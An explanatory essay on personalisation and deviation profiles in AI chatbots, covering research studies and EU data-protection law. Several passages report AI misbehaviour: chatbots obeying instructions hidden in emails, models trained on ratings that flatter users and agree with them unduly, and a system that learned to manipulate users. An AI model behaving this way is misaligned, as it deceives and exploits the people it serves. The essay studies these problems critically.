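Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right for people whom a statistical rule doesn't fit. They point out that developers usually train and judge such rules by average performance. A rule that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about the same person every time. A human recruiter who undervalues someone's CV does limited damage, because another recruiter may like it. If most employers buy the same software and it undervalues the CV, that person may never get an interview.

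Under the *right to be an exception*, a decision-maker may not presume that a rule suits a particular person. Before harming her, it must take enough care to rule out that she is an exception. The greater the harm, the more care it must take, so a brief check would be enough for a decision that could do little harm. Cen and Raghavan compare this with a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that struck down mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

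The right does not depend on proving that the rule made a mistake, which is often impossible. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he won't come to court, nobody will find out whether he would have come. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that decides by flipping a coin. It would wrong every defendant, including those whose cases it happened to decide correctly. Conversely, a careful decision-maker can make a mistake without violating anyone's right.

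Cen and Raghavan argue that even a very detailed profile would not automatically satisfy this right. A hospital program might predict how a patient will do by comparing her with similar past patients. Each detail it adds makes the comparison more relevant but leaves fewer patients to compare her with, and an unusual patient will run out of matches first. Some uncertainty also remains however much data the program has. A student's results, for example, depend on friends she hasn't met yet and on whether she takes a part-time job. The decision-maker therefore has to consider how uncertain the prediction is, as well as how closely it fits the individual.

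Discrimination law doesn't already provide this protection because, as Cen and Raghavan point out, the exceptions to a statistical rule don't always belong to particular demographic groups. With this protection, an applicant who is slow with a form but has no disability would gain a claim. She could ask the employer to show why it was confident that her slowness made her unsuitable for the job.

The proposal is less helpful when people compete for the same thing. Cen and Raghavan want uncertain decision-makers to choose the less harmful option, which makes sense for bail or a fraud accusation. But if two people apply for one job, rejecting either does similar harm, and the employer can't be cautious toward both. Cen and Raghavan also leave it to others to work out how to measure harm, so courts would have to decide how much certainty is enough for a loan, a job or a flat.

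### Can a good profile be the remedy?

There is a strong argument that unusual people need more profiling, not less. A generic model is also built around a norm, and it fails the people who are far from it every time they use it. Consider a website that logs people out after ten minutes. This suits most users, but someone who needs twenty minutes can never finish the form. If the site kept a record that she takes twice as long as other people, it could give her the time she needs. Likewise, speech recognition software that struggles with an unusual voice can learn from recordings of that one speaker. On this view, deleting deviation profiles to prevent discrimination would leave these people with a service designed for somebody else. (How much profiles help people with minority tastes is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

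The argument is right about generic models, but the same entry that extends her time limit kept the slow applicant from getting the job. The entry is accurate in both cases, but a company can use it either to adapt a service to her or to decide whether she deserves one. If the company sells a profile made to adapt a service, or changes its plans, the profile can end up being used to decide who deserves the service, so making it more accurate would not remove the risk.

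Good profiles are also hardest to build for the people who need them most. With only a few observations, a system that pulls its estimates toward the norm will treat an unusual user as more ordinary than she is. It can also make the opposite mistake by reading too much into those few observations. When Balepur and colleagues interviewed researchers about the profiles their assistant had written, a recurring complaint was that it took something true of a few of a person's papers and applied it to all of her work. Automated graders were no better at predicting which profiles and reports people would find satisfactory than if they had given the most common verdict every time. A developer who relies on such graders may wrongly believe that its profiles fit unusual users.

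A user profile can help only someone who has one. Treviranus's friend was crossing the road rather than riding in the car, so the car's software would have had no record of how she moves.

Some of these needs can be met without a profile. The website could let anyone extend the time limit by pressing a button, which would help the slow user without recording that she is slow. This works for needs that the designers have thought of and a user can easily express. It would do less for someone with an unusual voice, because she can't show the software how she pronounces words by pressing a button.

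## What personalisation gives users, and what refusing it costs

A generic model has to give everyone the same kind of answer, so it will disappoint anyone who wants something else. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users want short answers and 40% want long ones. If the chatbot always answers briefly, it satisfies only the 60%. With a profile that is right about each user 80% of the time, it would satisfy 80% of both groups, so the minority would gain much more than the majority would lose.

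| | Satisfied among those who want short answers | Satisfied among those who want long answers | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers for everyone | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Profile that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Long answers only on strong evidence | 99% | 50% | 79% |

The last row describes a more cautious system, which has strong evidence about half of the people who want long answers and misleading evidence about 1% of those who don't.

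Profiles help less when a preference is rare. If only 10% of users wanted long answers, giving everyone short answers would satisfy 90% of them, while a profile that was 80% accurate for both groups would satisfy only 80%. Of the users it marked as wanting long answers, 69% would want short ones. A company that wanted the highest average satisfaction would therefore ignore the profile and give everyone short answers, including the 10% who wanted long ones.

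But answers differ in more than length. If users also split 60/40 on formality and on technical detail, and the three preferences are independent, the majority's choice on all three suits only 22% of people. Most people are therefore in the minority on at least one preference, even if they are ordinary in most ways. A profile that is right 80% of the time about each preference would get all three right for 51% of people.

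### The case for learning individual preferences

In a June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea bases the case for personalisation on this kind of averaging. Developers train a chatbot on the judgements of a few thousand people and then offer it to billions, which Gârbacea compares to making one shoe size for everybody. Gârbacea also argues that most users' apparent satisfaction doesn't show that today's chatbots are good enough, because those users have never seen what a personalised system would give them, and a high average can hide a badly served minority.

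Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. The table shows that this depends on how the system handles uncertainty. With the 80% profile, a fifth of the majority would start getting answers they don't want, compared with almost none with the cautious system. The paper recommends this kind of caution and suggests that a system should ask when it is unsure.

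Gârbacea describes serving only majority preferences as "manipulation", a broad use of the word that is easier to defend for opinions than for answer length. The paper cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. If people's views drift toward a chatbot's without their noticing, the influence is hidden, though perhaps not intended. Personalisation could also have the opposite effect, by confirming whatever people already think.

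Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues made a more cautious version of the case two years earlier, in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024). They compare a generic model to an off-the-shelf suit, which best fits someone of average build. They expect personalised models to save users time, respect a wider range of values, and serve people whose dialects or disabilities current models handle badly.

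They also argue that the benefits and the risks are often closely connected. It is easier to depend too much on a more useful assistant, and people may tell a more sympathetic one things they later regret sharing. They propose *bounded personalisation*, in which users can adapt a system freely within limits that depend on the risk. They leave open who should set the limits, which is a hard question because a company that profits from dependence has a reason to set them loosely.

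### How much people gain

Gârbacea describes the risks of personalisation as manageable and the losses from refusing it as certain. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how large those losses are. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of the open model Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One version was unmodified. The researchers had trained another on everyone's earlier ratings, pooled. A third had the same kind of training plus ten vectors specific to the person, and a fourth received a written description of the person in its prompt.

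| Version | How often people preferred its first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the individual's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People liked the individually trained version best, but the pooled version had three quarters of the same advantage in ratings. The pooled version has no information about the person using it, so it is a better generic model. People said they would pay only ten cents more for a weekly subscription to the individual version than to the pooled one.

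Individual training may be able to do more than this. People had given only about 45 ratings each on average, and the model was small. An average gain of 1.5 points could also hide a much larger gain for people with unusual tastes. But the pooled version may already have been adapting to people through their questions, since a question often indicates what kind of answer the person wants.

The version with a written description did poorly mostly because it wrote the shortest replies, and people tended to choose longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, most of its disadvantage disappeared. The individually trained version remained ahead of the unmodified one.

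Some of what people rewarded may be bad for them. They gave higher ratings to replies in which the model flattered them or acted like a friend, although specific, concrete advice mattered more. Training on ratings, whether pooled or individual, made the model more inclined to do both, so refusing individual profiles would not get rid of the flattery.

Google DeepMind's five-day trial with 992 people, published in September 2026, found even less benefit from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants found the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, with each session. These ratings rose about equally fast whether or not the chatbot had earlier information about them, and repeated use explained more of the increase than personalisation did.

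At the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. One of those groups had a chatbot that was supposed to remember earlier conversations, but there weren't any yet. The instructions to personalise may therefore have put people off, rather than any information the chatbot had about them.

The trial also found one possible benefit. After five days, people in the other two groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot used their survey answers were not.

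The chatbots in this trial used only what participants had stated and were told not to speculate further, so the results provide little evidence about inferred traits. A profile may also have a larger effect in other settings, because these participants described their relationships in every session, and even a chatbot with no memory can learn a lot about someone from one long conversation.

### A model that emulates one person

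Perhaps these gains are small because the personalisation was shallow. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) dismisses the memory features of current chatbots as little more than lists of facts, such as where someone lives. Branwen proposes replacing the general assistant with a "guardian angel", a model trained to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences.

The model would train on everything its user had written, and keep training as she wrote more and corrected its mistakes. Several copies would run side by side, and when they disagreed about what she would want, the system would ask her and learn from the answer. It would ask many questions at first, but later it would do most of her work and ask only a few hard ones a day.

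Branwen also wants personalisation for protection. An ordinary chatbot may follow instructions hidden in an email because it obeys anyone who seems to be giving orders. A model of Branwen would treat an email asking for her passwords as she would. Her great-aunt, who no longer trusts herself to recognise phone scams, already gets similar protection from her daughter, who screens her calls.

The proposal depends on two claims. The first is that the main differences between people, such as personality and moral values, take "perhaps kilobits of information" to describe. If so, the system could learn them from well-chosen questions instead of millions of words.

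This is plausible for what questionnaires measure. A personality test with 300 five-option questions yields at most about 700 bits. But a guardian angel needs to know what someone would choose, and a questionnaire may leave much of that out.

*PRISM-X* includes a rough test of this. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and wishes for how AI should behave, then showed it that person's four conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings matched the favourite in their ranking 69% of the time, so the description took GPT-4o about a third of the way from guessing to that level of consistency. Some of that success needed no knowledge of the individual, because almost everyone tended to prefer longer replies.

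Branwen could fairly object that GPT-4o is old and that the descriptions did not come from well-chosen questions. Yet Branwen also complains of bad imitations by current chatbots, even though they have access to millions of words of Branwen's writing. Branwen blames the training that gives chatbots their standard personality, not a shortage of information. That may be right, but the claim about kilobits still lacks a demonstration, and Branwen's own prototype is meant to start from about a gigabyte of text, or eight billion bits.

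If the claim is true, a few kilobits would be far more than enough to identify someone, because picking out one person among everyone alive takes only about 33 bits. They would also fit in a few text messages, so they would be easy to copy.

The second claim is that the system can be trusted because it is "by definition, allied with its principal", the user. A definition can't guarantee this, because a model that emulates a user well will also emulate her weaknesses, such as buying things on impulse at 1 a.m. Branwen answers that the model should also help her live up to her ideals, but then someone has to decide which of her habits express her values and which are lapses.

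A good emulation would also be valuable to her enemies. A scammer with a copy could try a thousand messages on it and send her the one that worked best. Branwen acknowledges that the system would hold "the most sensitive possible data" and wants it to run on tamper-proof, encrypted servers.

The proposal avoids some of the problems with training on approval. The model would learn mainly from what its user writes and corrects, so it would be rewarded less for flattering her. But the model would cost more than $1,000 a month at first, which most people could not afford. Branwen has founded a company to build it, and so has a financial interest in arguing for it.

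### When the safe answer depends on the user

The benefits are clearer where a generic answer can hurt someone. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, give the example of a sympathetic reply that comforts one person and contributes to the death of another who is already suicidal. They wrote or collected 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years she still loves. Six models answered each question with and without ten facts about the user, including age, job, health and emotional state.

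With these facts, the average safety rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. The test measured sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the reply suited the user's circumstances. A model that knows nothing about those circumstances can hardly score well on the last measure, so part of the gain is built into the test.

The researchers also built a system that asks for the most important facts before it answers. It raised ratings by up to 31.6%, compared with 43.2% when the model had all ten facts, and asked only 2.7 questions on average. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require a stored profile.

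Waiting for users to volunteer the facts works less well. In a second experiment, *Safe for Whom?* added up to five facts about the user to each request for advice. Some versions used the facts people said they would be most likely to mention, and others used those that health and finance professionals considered most important. Neither raised the safety scores for vulnerable users to the level the replies had received when the grader knew nothing about the user. The grader was a language model, and the researchers did not systematically check its scores against experts' judgements. For users with few vulnerabilities, the generic advice was already safe.

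A model also has to use the information it has about a user. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), most models overlooked users' medical conditions. Their safety scores averaged 10.3% where a user's physical health was at risk and 16.7% where mental health was. Two Claude models did much better, so the failure was avoidable even then.

These results are a problem for Gârbacea's version of bounded personalisation, which would keep safety-critical information the same for everyone. The facts about a drug should not change with the reader's tastes, but a pregnant woman and a man with kidney disease need different warnings about the same painkiller. If a system gives both of them every warning, they may miss the ones that matter to them.

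### What personalisation does to the answers

Personalisation can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues, whose side-jobs test showed how profiles narrow advice, measured three such effects in PRISK, an evaluation published in August 2026. When the same 13 models had a user profile or memories of past conversations, their scores fell on average by 45.9% on leaving out irrelevant personal details, 41.7% on including useful options, and 61.7% on avoiding undue agreement with the user.

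Adding a user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge, although the user's identity had no bearing on the answers. In another test, reversing a preference in the profile switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side. Users would welcome this when they want a restaurant recommendation, but not when they want a neutral comparison of two careers, and they might not realise that their profile had determined the result.

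Most of the harm came from the profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant details when it could only look up past conversations, and 12.0 when it had the profile. The look-up system first checked whether a question needed any memories, whereas the profile was in every prompt. When the model had both the profile and the look-up system, asking it to consider whether the personal information was necessary raised its score from 15.6 to 91.0. The same instruction helped much less with narrowed advice, raising the share of useful options the model mentioned only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it had no personal information.

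PRISK probably makes personalisation look worse than it is in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the memories themselves and left out anything that would help answer the question, so using them could do little good. An answer with fewer useful options may also be better than a long list if it picks the right ones. Wang and colleagues accept that some of these changes may be welcome, and their human graders' opinions of how useful an answer was did not closely follow the measured changes.

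In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find out a new user's preferences by asking. They ran 21 models on ten sets of questions, with other language models playing the users. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29%), the personalised answers suited the user worse on average than generic ones. The share of individual answers that were worse may be different, because a combination with a good average can still include many bad answers.

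The models often failed because they answered before asking enough. They could exchange up to five turns with the user but asked only about 1.4 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit the user better. Personalising also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8% when the models had a complete list of the user's preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Accuracy fell most in maths. Explaining a problem without calculus, for example, may require a different solution, and the models were worse at finding one. These models are now old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

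### What each benefit requires

Much of the case for user models doesn't require a deviation profile. The table separates three things a system might need.

| Benefit | Are the user's own instructions enough? | Does it need comparison with other users? | Does it need a sensitive trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred length, tone and format | Usually | No | No |
| More time, captions or larger text | Usually | No | No, though the setting may hint at one |
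| Safe advice about health or money | Yes, if the system asks the right questions | Rarely | Often |
| Recommendations of unfamiliar films | No | Yes | No |
| Recognising an unusual voice | No, it needs recordings | Mainly at the start | No, though a recording may reveal one |
| Noticing a crisis that she never mentions | No | Not if her own past is the norm | It infers one |

Instructions work well for style because people know what they want and don't change their minds often. When participants in *PRISM-X* saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. They also rated methods that use explicit preferences and feedback as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer things about them (52). They were least comfortable with systems that used their psychological traits or bodily signals.

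In the opening example, suppose the chatbot gives short answers by default and offers a setting for long ones. If half of the people who want long answers use it, 80% of all users are satisfied. This is the same share as with the profile, but with no wrong guesses about the majority. However, the other half of the minority still gets short answers, and only people the default doesn't suit have to change the setting. Kirk and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, warning that minority communities may have to do most of the adapting.

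Comparison with other users is hardest to avoid when someone can't say what she wants because she hasn't encountered it yet. A film service can predict whether she will like an unfamiliar film from what people with similar tastes thought of it. Comparison matters less for writing in her style, since Qiu and colleagues got most of their improvement from a customer's own past reviews. A developer can also learn from many people's ratings without recording how any one of them differs from the others, as the pooled model in *PRISM-X* shows.

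Sensitive traits matter most for safety, but usually only for the question at hand. A chatbot can ask whether someone is pregnant before recommending a painkiller, and then forget the answer. Storing a trait makes more sense when overlooking it once could be disastrous and the user may not think to mention it. A severe drug allergy, for example, is dangerous to forget and of little use to an employer or an advertiser. A history of self-harm, one of the ten facts that Wu and colleagues gave their models, is just as dangerous to overlook but could harm the user far more if it leaked.

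## What data protection law says about profiles and inferences

The broadest legal limits on user profiles are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to companies based in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It covers an employer who profiles job applicants, but it exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover someone who uses an AI agent to profile a former partner.

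Suppose an American company's chatbot keeps a deviation profile of a user in Lyon, with four entries:

- She wants longer answers than 95% of users do.
- She writes at 4 a.m. much more often than most users.
- She buys things on impulse more often than most users.
- She asks for Ramadan recipes much more often than most users.

The company uses the profile to adjust the chatbot's answers. Later, the company considers using the profile to choose adverts as well, and a lender offers to buy it.

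### Is the profile personal data?

Under the GDPR, *personal data* means any information relating to a person who is or could be identified, directly or indirectly. All four entries in the profile are personal data because the company attaches the profile to her account. A list of unlabelled numbers would be too if it were attached to the account. The norm isn't personal data if it is an average from which nobody can identify an individual, but the company needs a legal ground for using other people's data to calculate it.

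The position is less simple if the company replaces her name with a code before selling the profile. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered such data in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to the names. Several people complained that the Board hadn't told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

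The Court held that a person's opinions are information relating to that person. But it also held that coded data are not personal data for everyone who holds them. They are personal for anyone with means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, and may not be for a recipient without such means. The Board could identify the people who had commented, so its duty to tell them who would receive their data applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them. (The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way.)

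The chatbot company would therefore have to tell the user about the sale, but the lender might not hold personal data if it had no realistic way to find out whose profile it was. In a 2016 case, the Court discounted methods of identifying someone that take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested already identified many forum users for a few dollars each. As such agents improve, a file that wasn't personal data when the lender bought it could become personal data, even if nobody changes it.

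### Building the profile and reusing it

The GDPR defines *profiling* as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as their preferences, interests, behaviour, health or economic situation. A deviation profile will nearly always meet this definition, but a note that only records the town a user mentioned may not, because it doesn't evaluate the user.

The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general, but the company needs a legal ground for it, as it does for any use of personal data. It would most likely rely on the user's consent, on needing the profile for a contract with her, or on a *legitimate interest* that her own interests and rights do not override.

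The Court read these grounds narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023). Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining people's Facebook data with data about their activity on other websites and in Meta's other apps without their consent. Meta argued that it had promised users a personalised service and needed the data to provide it. The Court ruled that processing is necessary for a contract only if the company can't deliver the main service without it. It said that personalised content may be useful, but a social network can work without it.

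The Court also held that Meta couldn't rely on legitimate interests to personalise adverts with these data. Meta needed users' consent, and users had to be able to refuse without giving up the service altogether, though the Court accepted that Meta might charge those who refused an appropriate fee for an alternative.

By this reasoning, a profile isn't necessary for the contract with the user if the chatbot can answer questions without one. The contract is a better justification for profiling in Branwen's proposed guardian angel, because the profile is the product. The company could probably justify the longer answers by its legitimate interests, since the user would expect and welcome them, but it would need her consent for the adverts.

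The principle of *purpose limitation* covers the sale to the lender. A company must state why it is collecting data and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are, and what could happen to the person. Adjusting the length of someone's answers has little to do with deciding whether to lend her money, so the sale would almost certainly require her consent. This rule addresses the danger that a company will use an accurate entry to decide whether somebody deserves a service. It is hard to enforce because she wouldn't see the sale that led to the lender's refusal.

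Even when a user consents, the GDPR limits the data a company may process to what is necessary for its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to advertising in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, October 2024). The privacy activist Max Schrems had received adverts aimed at gay people, although he hadn't stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. The Court held that Meta may not combine and analyse all the data it has obtained about someone for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It left national courts to decide how long Meta may use the data for this purpose.

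Data must also be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so a company that bases decisions on the 95% entry should recalculate the norm as its other users change.

### When an ordinary habit counts as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The ten exceptions include explicit consent and certain medical uses, but not a company's legitimate interests or a contract with the user.

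Whether this prohibition covers Ramadan recipes depends on whether data can reveal a trait they don't mention. The CJEU had to decide that question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. The head of an organisation that received such funds refused to file a declaration.

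A partner's name usually indicates the declarant's sexual orientation, though the name isn't itself a sensitive trait. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the Court held that Article 9 covers data that someone can compare with other information to deduce a sensitive trait. Publishing the names therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

The Court went further in its 2023 Meta ruling, holding that Meta could be processing sensitive data when it linked a user's account to visits to websites such as dating sites, even if the information revealed was wrong and even if Meta wasn't trying to obtain it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set. In the Schrems case, the Court held that a person can make a trait public without giving up protection for other data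 about it. Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion, but this didn't entitle Meta to process data about his sexual orientation from other apps and websites.

The recipes entry is probably sensitive on this reading. The 4 a.m. entry is harder to classify because, in the earlier example, the probability of an illness was only 6% given this habit alone, but 62% given four such habits. The Court hasn't said how high the probability must be for an entry to count as sensitive. In a 2024 case about medicines sold through Amazon (C-21/23), it held that orders for over-the-counter medicines are health data even though the customer might be buying for somebody else.

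### Does this make nearly all data sensitive?

Almost any habit is slightly more common in one religion, ethnic group or party than in another. If every such correlation counted, Article 9 would cover shopping lists, postcodes and first names. A supermarket would need explicit consent, or another of the ten exceptions, to record what a loyalty-card customer bought. People would face more consent forms, which they would probably accept without reading, and regulators would have to choose which of millions of violations to pursue. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, a law firm's note on the Lithuanian case, warned of far-reaching consequences. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole GDPR, arguing that regulators have interpreted it into a "law of everything".

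The objection is right about where an unlimited reading would lead, but it is weaker once a company has drawn an inference. A profile entry that reads "probably has diabetes" concerns health, even though most such flags for rare traits are wrong. The problem is with inferences that someone could draw but hasn't. For these, a court could ask how strongly the data point to the trait and whether the company has any reason to use them that way. Neither test is entirely satisfactory. A company could get below a 50% threshold by deleting one of the four habits and keeping the other three. And a system that picks adverts by predicted clicks could treat ill people differently without anyone intending to infer illness.

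Article 9 is also too narrow in some ways. Its list of specially protected data doesn't include impulsive buying, loneliness, gullibility or debt, so the part of a profile most useful to a manipulator may get only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

### What the user can demand

The GDPR gives the user in Lyon several rights, and the company must normally act on requests to use them within a month and free of charge. Some of these rights work better than others for inferences.

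| What she can demand | Article | Main limit for an inferred entry |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data | 15 | It must not harm other people's rights |
| Correction | 16 | An estimate can be sound even if it is wrong about her |
| Deletion | 17 | She needs a ground, such as having withdrawn consent |
| Transfer to another service | 20 | It covers only data that she "provided" |
| An end to profiling for direct marketing | 21 | None |
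| An end to profiling based on legitimate interests | 21 | The company can show compelling reasons to continue |

The right to a copy of one's data can be useful even to people with no special interest in privacy. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a collection of reports from the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions Uber drivers who requested their data to defend their rights as workers. The GDPR also requires companies to communicate in an intelligible form, so sending someone 128 unlabelled numbers would hardly be enough.

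Factual entries in a profile are easy to correct. If a user's profile wrongly lists her home as Paris, she can have it changed to Lyon. But if the company has calculated that she has a 62% chance of a certain illness, the estimate may still be sound even if she is healthy, because it was only a probability. She can ask the company to add a statement, for example that she writes at 4 a.m. because she works nights. However, she would then have to reveal more about herself to correct a guess, as with ChatGPT's age checks.

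She would have more rights if the lender used the profile to refuse her a loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or job application has such an effect, but giving someone a longer answer doesn't. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can still demand that a human review the decision, give her view and contest it. Decisions made under any of these exceptions may not use Article 9 data unless she has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

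Companies could once easily avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court closed much of this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

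In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people refused this way are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, but the company could explain how much the outcome would have changed if the data had been different. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

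A useful explanation of a deviation profile would include the norm. If a lender marks down people who buy on impulse, an applicant needs to know what norm the lender compared her with and how much closer to it she would have had to be to avoid being marked down. The lender could tell her this without revealing data about any other individual.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that EU law protects the data people supply much better than the conclusions companies draw from that data. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. People could find it hard to learn about inferences, correct them or have them deleted, often because companies' interests in trade secrets and intellectual property weighed against the individual's rights.

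Wachter and Mittelstadt traced this to the Court's rulings. In 2014 the Court held that the facts about the applicant in an immigration file were personal data, but the legal analysis wasn't. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an accountancy exam were the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correction didn't let the candidate change wrong answers. The Court said in such cases that data protection law isn't meant to ensure that decisions are accurate. Someone who thinks an evaluation is wrong has to use whatever law governs that kind of decision, such as employment law.

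Their proposed remedy is a *right to reasonable inferences*. It would apply to high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify and play a part in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the company would have to explain:

1. why these data are an acceptable basis for it,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision,
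3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

Suppose the lender wants to predict from the 4 a.m. entry whether the user in Lyon will repay. The proposal requires more than accuracy. Even if people who write at 4 a.m. default more often, the lender would have to justify using someone's sleeping habits at all. This requirement makes the right difficult to apply, because reasonable people disagree about which data are acceptable. Insurers already charge young drivers more, for example, although a careful 19-year-old can't change her age. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would also have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

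The Court has since answered part of the complaint in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. The paper treated it as an open question whether an inference must be intentional or reliable to count as sensitive, and the Meta ruling decided that it doesn't have to be either. *SCHUFA* extended Article 22 to many scores, and *Dun & Bradstreet* gave people a right to a usable explanation and stopped companies from deciding for themselves what is a trade secret. In *SCHUFA* the Court referred to a duty to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, which resembles the third part of the justification the paper proposed.

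But these improvements mainly help people who have already been subjected to a significant decision. No ruling requires a company to justify an inference in advance to the person it concerns. An inference that affects only the adverts or advice someone sees will usually fall outside Article 22.

### EU rules on manipulation and advertising

Several newer EU laws limit what companies may do with profiles, and all of the rules in the table apply in December 2026.

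| Rule | What it bans | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems that manipulate people or exploit certain vulnerabilities, if significant harm is likely | February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Adverts on online platforms based on profiling with Article 9 data | February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Adverts based on profiling, if the platform is reasonably certain the user is a minor | February 2024 |
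| Regulation 2024/900, Article 18 | Online political adverts targeted with personal data, unless strict conditions are met | October 2025 |

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closest to a general ban on manipulation. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement at 2 August 2026, so the bans have had little time to produce cases. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the manipulation ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also materially distort people's behaviour or aim to, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

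According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulation does not require intent. The ban could therefore cover a system that learned from users' ratings to manipulate them, like the one Williams and colleagues trained. Ordinary flattery would probably not cause enough harm to be banned, though Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require harm.

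The separate ban on exploitation covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A loan offer timed for a customer's most impulsive hour might be illegal if the system exploited her poverty, but impulsiveness alone isn't one of the listed grounds. Either way, she would have to show that the offer distorted her decision, which is hard when she can't see what other customers were offered. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's guidelines also treat adverts based on users' preferences as "not inherently manipulative", provided they don't use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities.

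Article 5 also bans some *social scoring*. A company may not use an AI system to score people on their behaviour or personality over time if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context or treatment out of proportion to what they did. A landlord who turned tenants away because of how they talked to a chatbot could violate this rule.

The Digital Services Act is easier to apply because nobody has to prove harm. It bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, even if the user has explicitly consented to the use of that data under the GDPR. If a profile entry about recipes reveals a user's religion, a social network can't use it to choose her adverts. In 2024, after the Commission asked about the practice, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by group membership, which could have revealed sensitive traits.

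However, the ban covers only online platforms, services that store what users supply and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that definition, so a company could argue that adverts beside a chatbot's answers fall under the GDPR alone, even though users may reveal more to a chatbot than on a social network.

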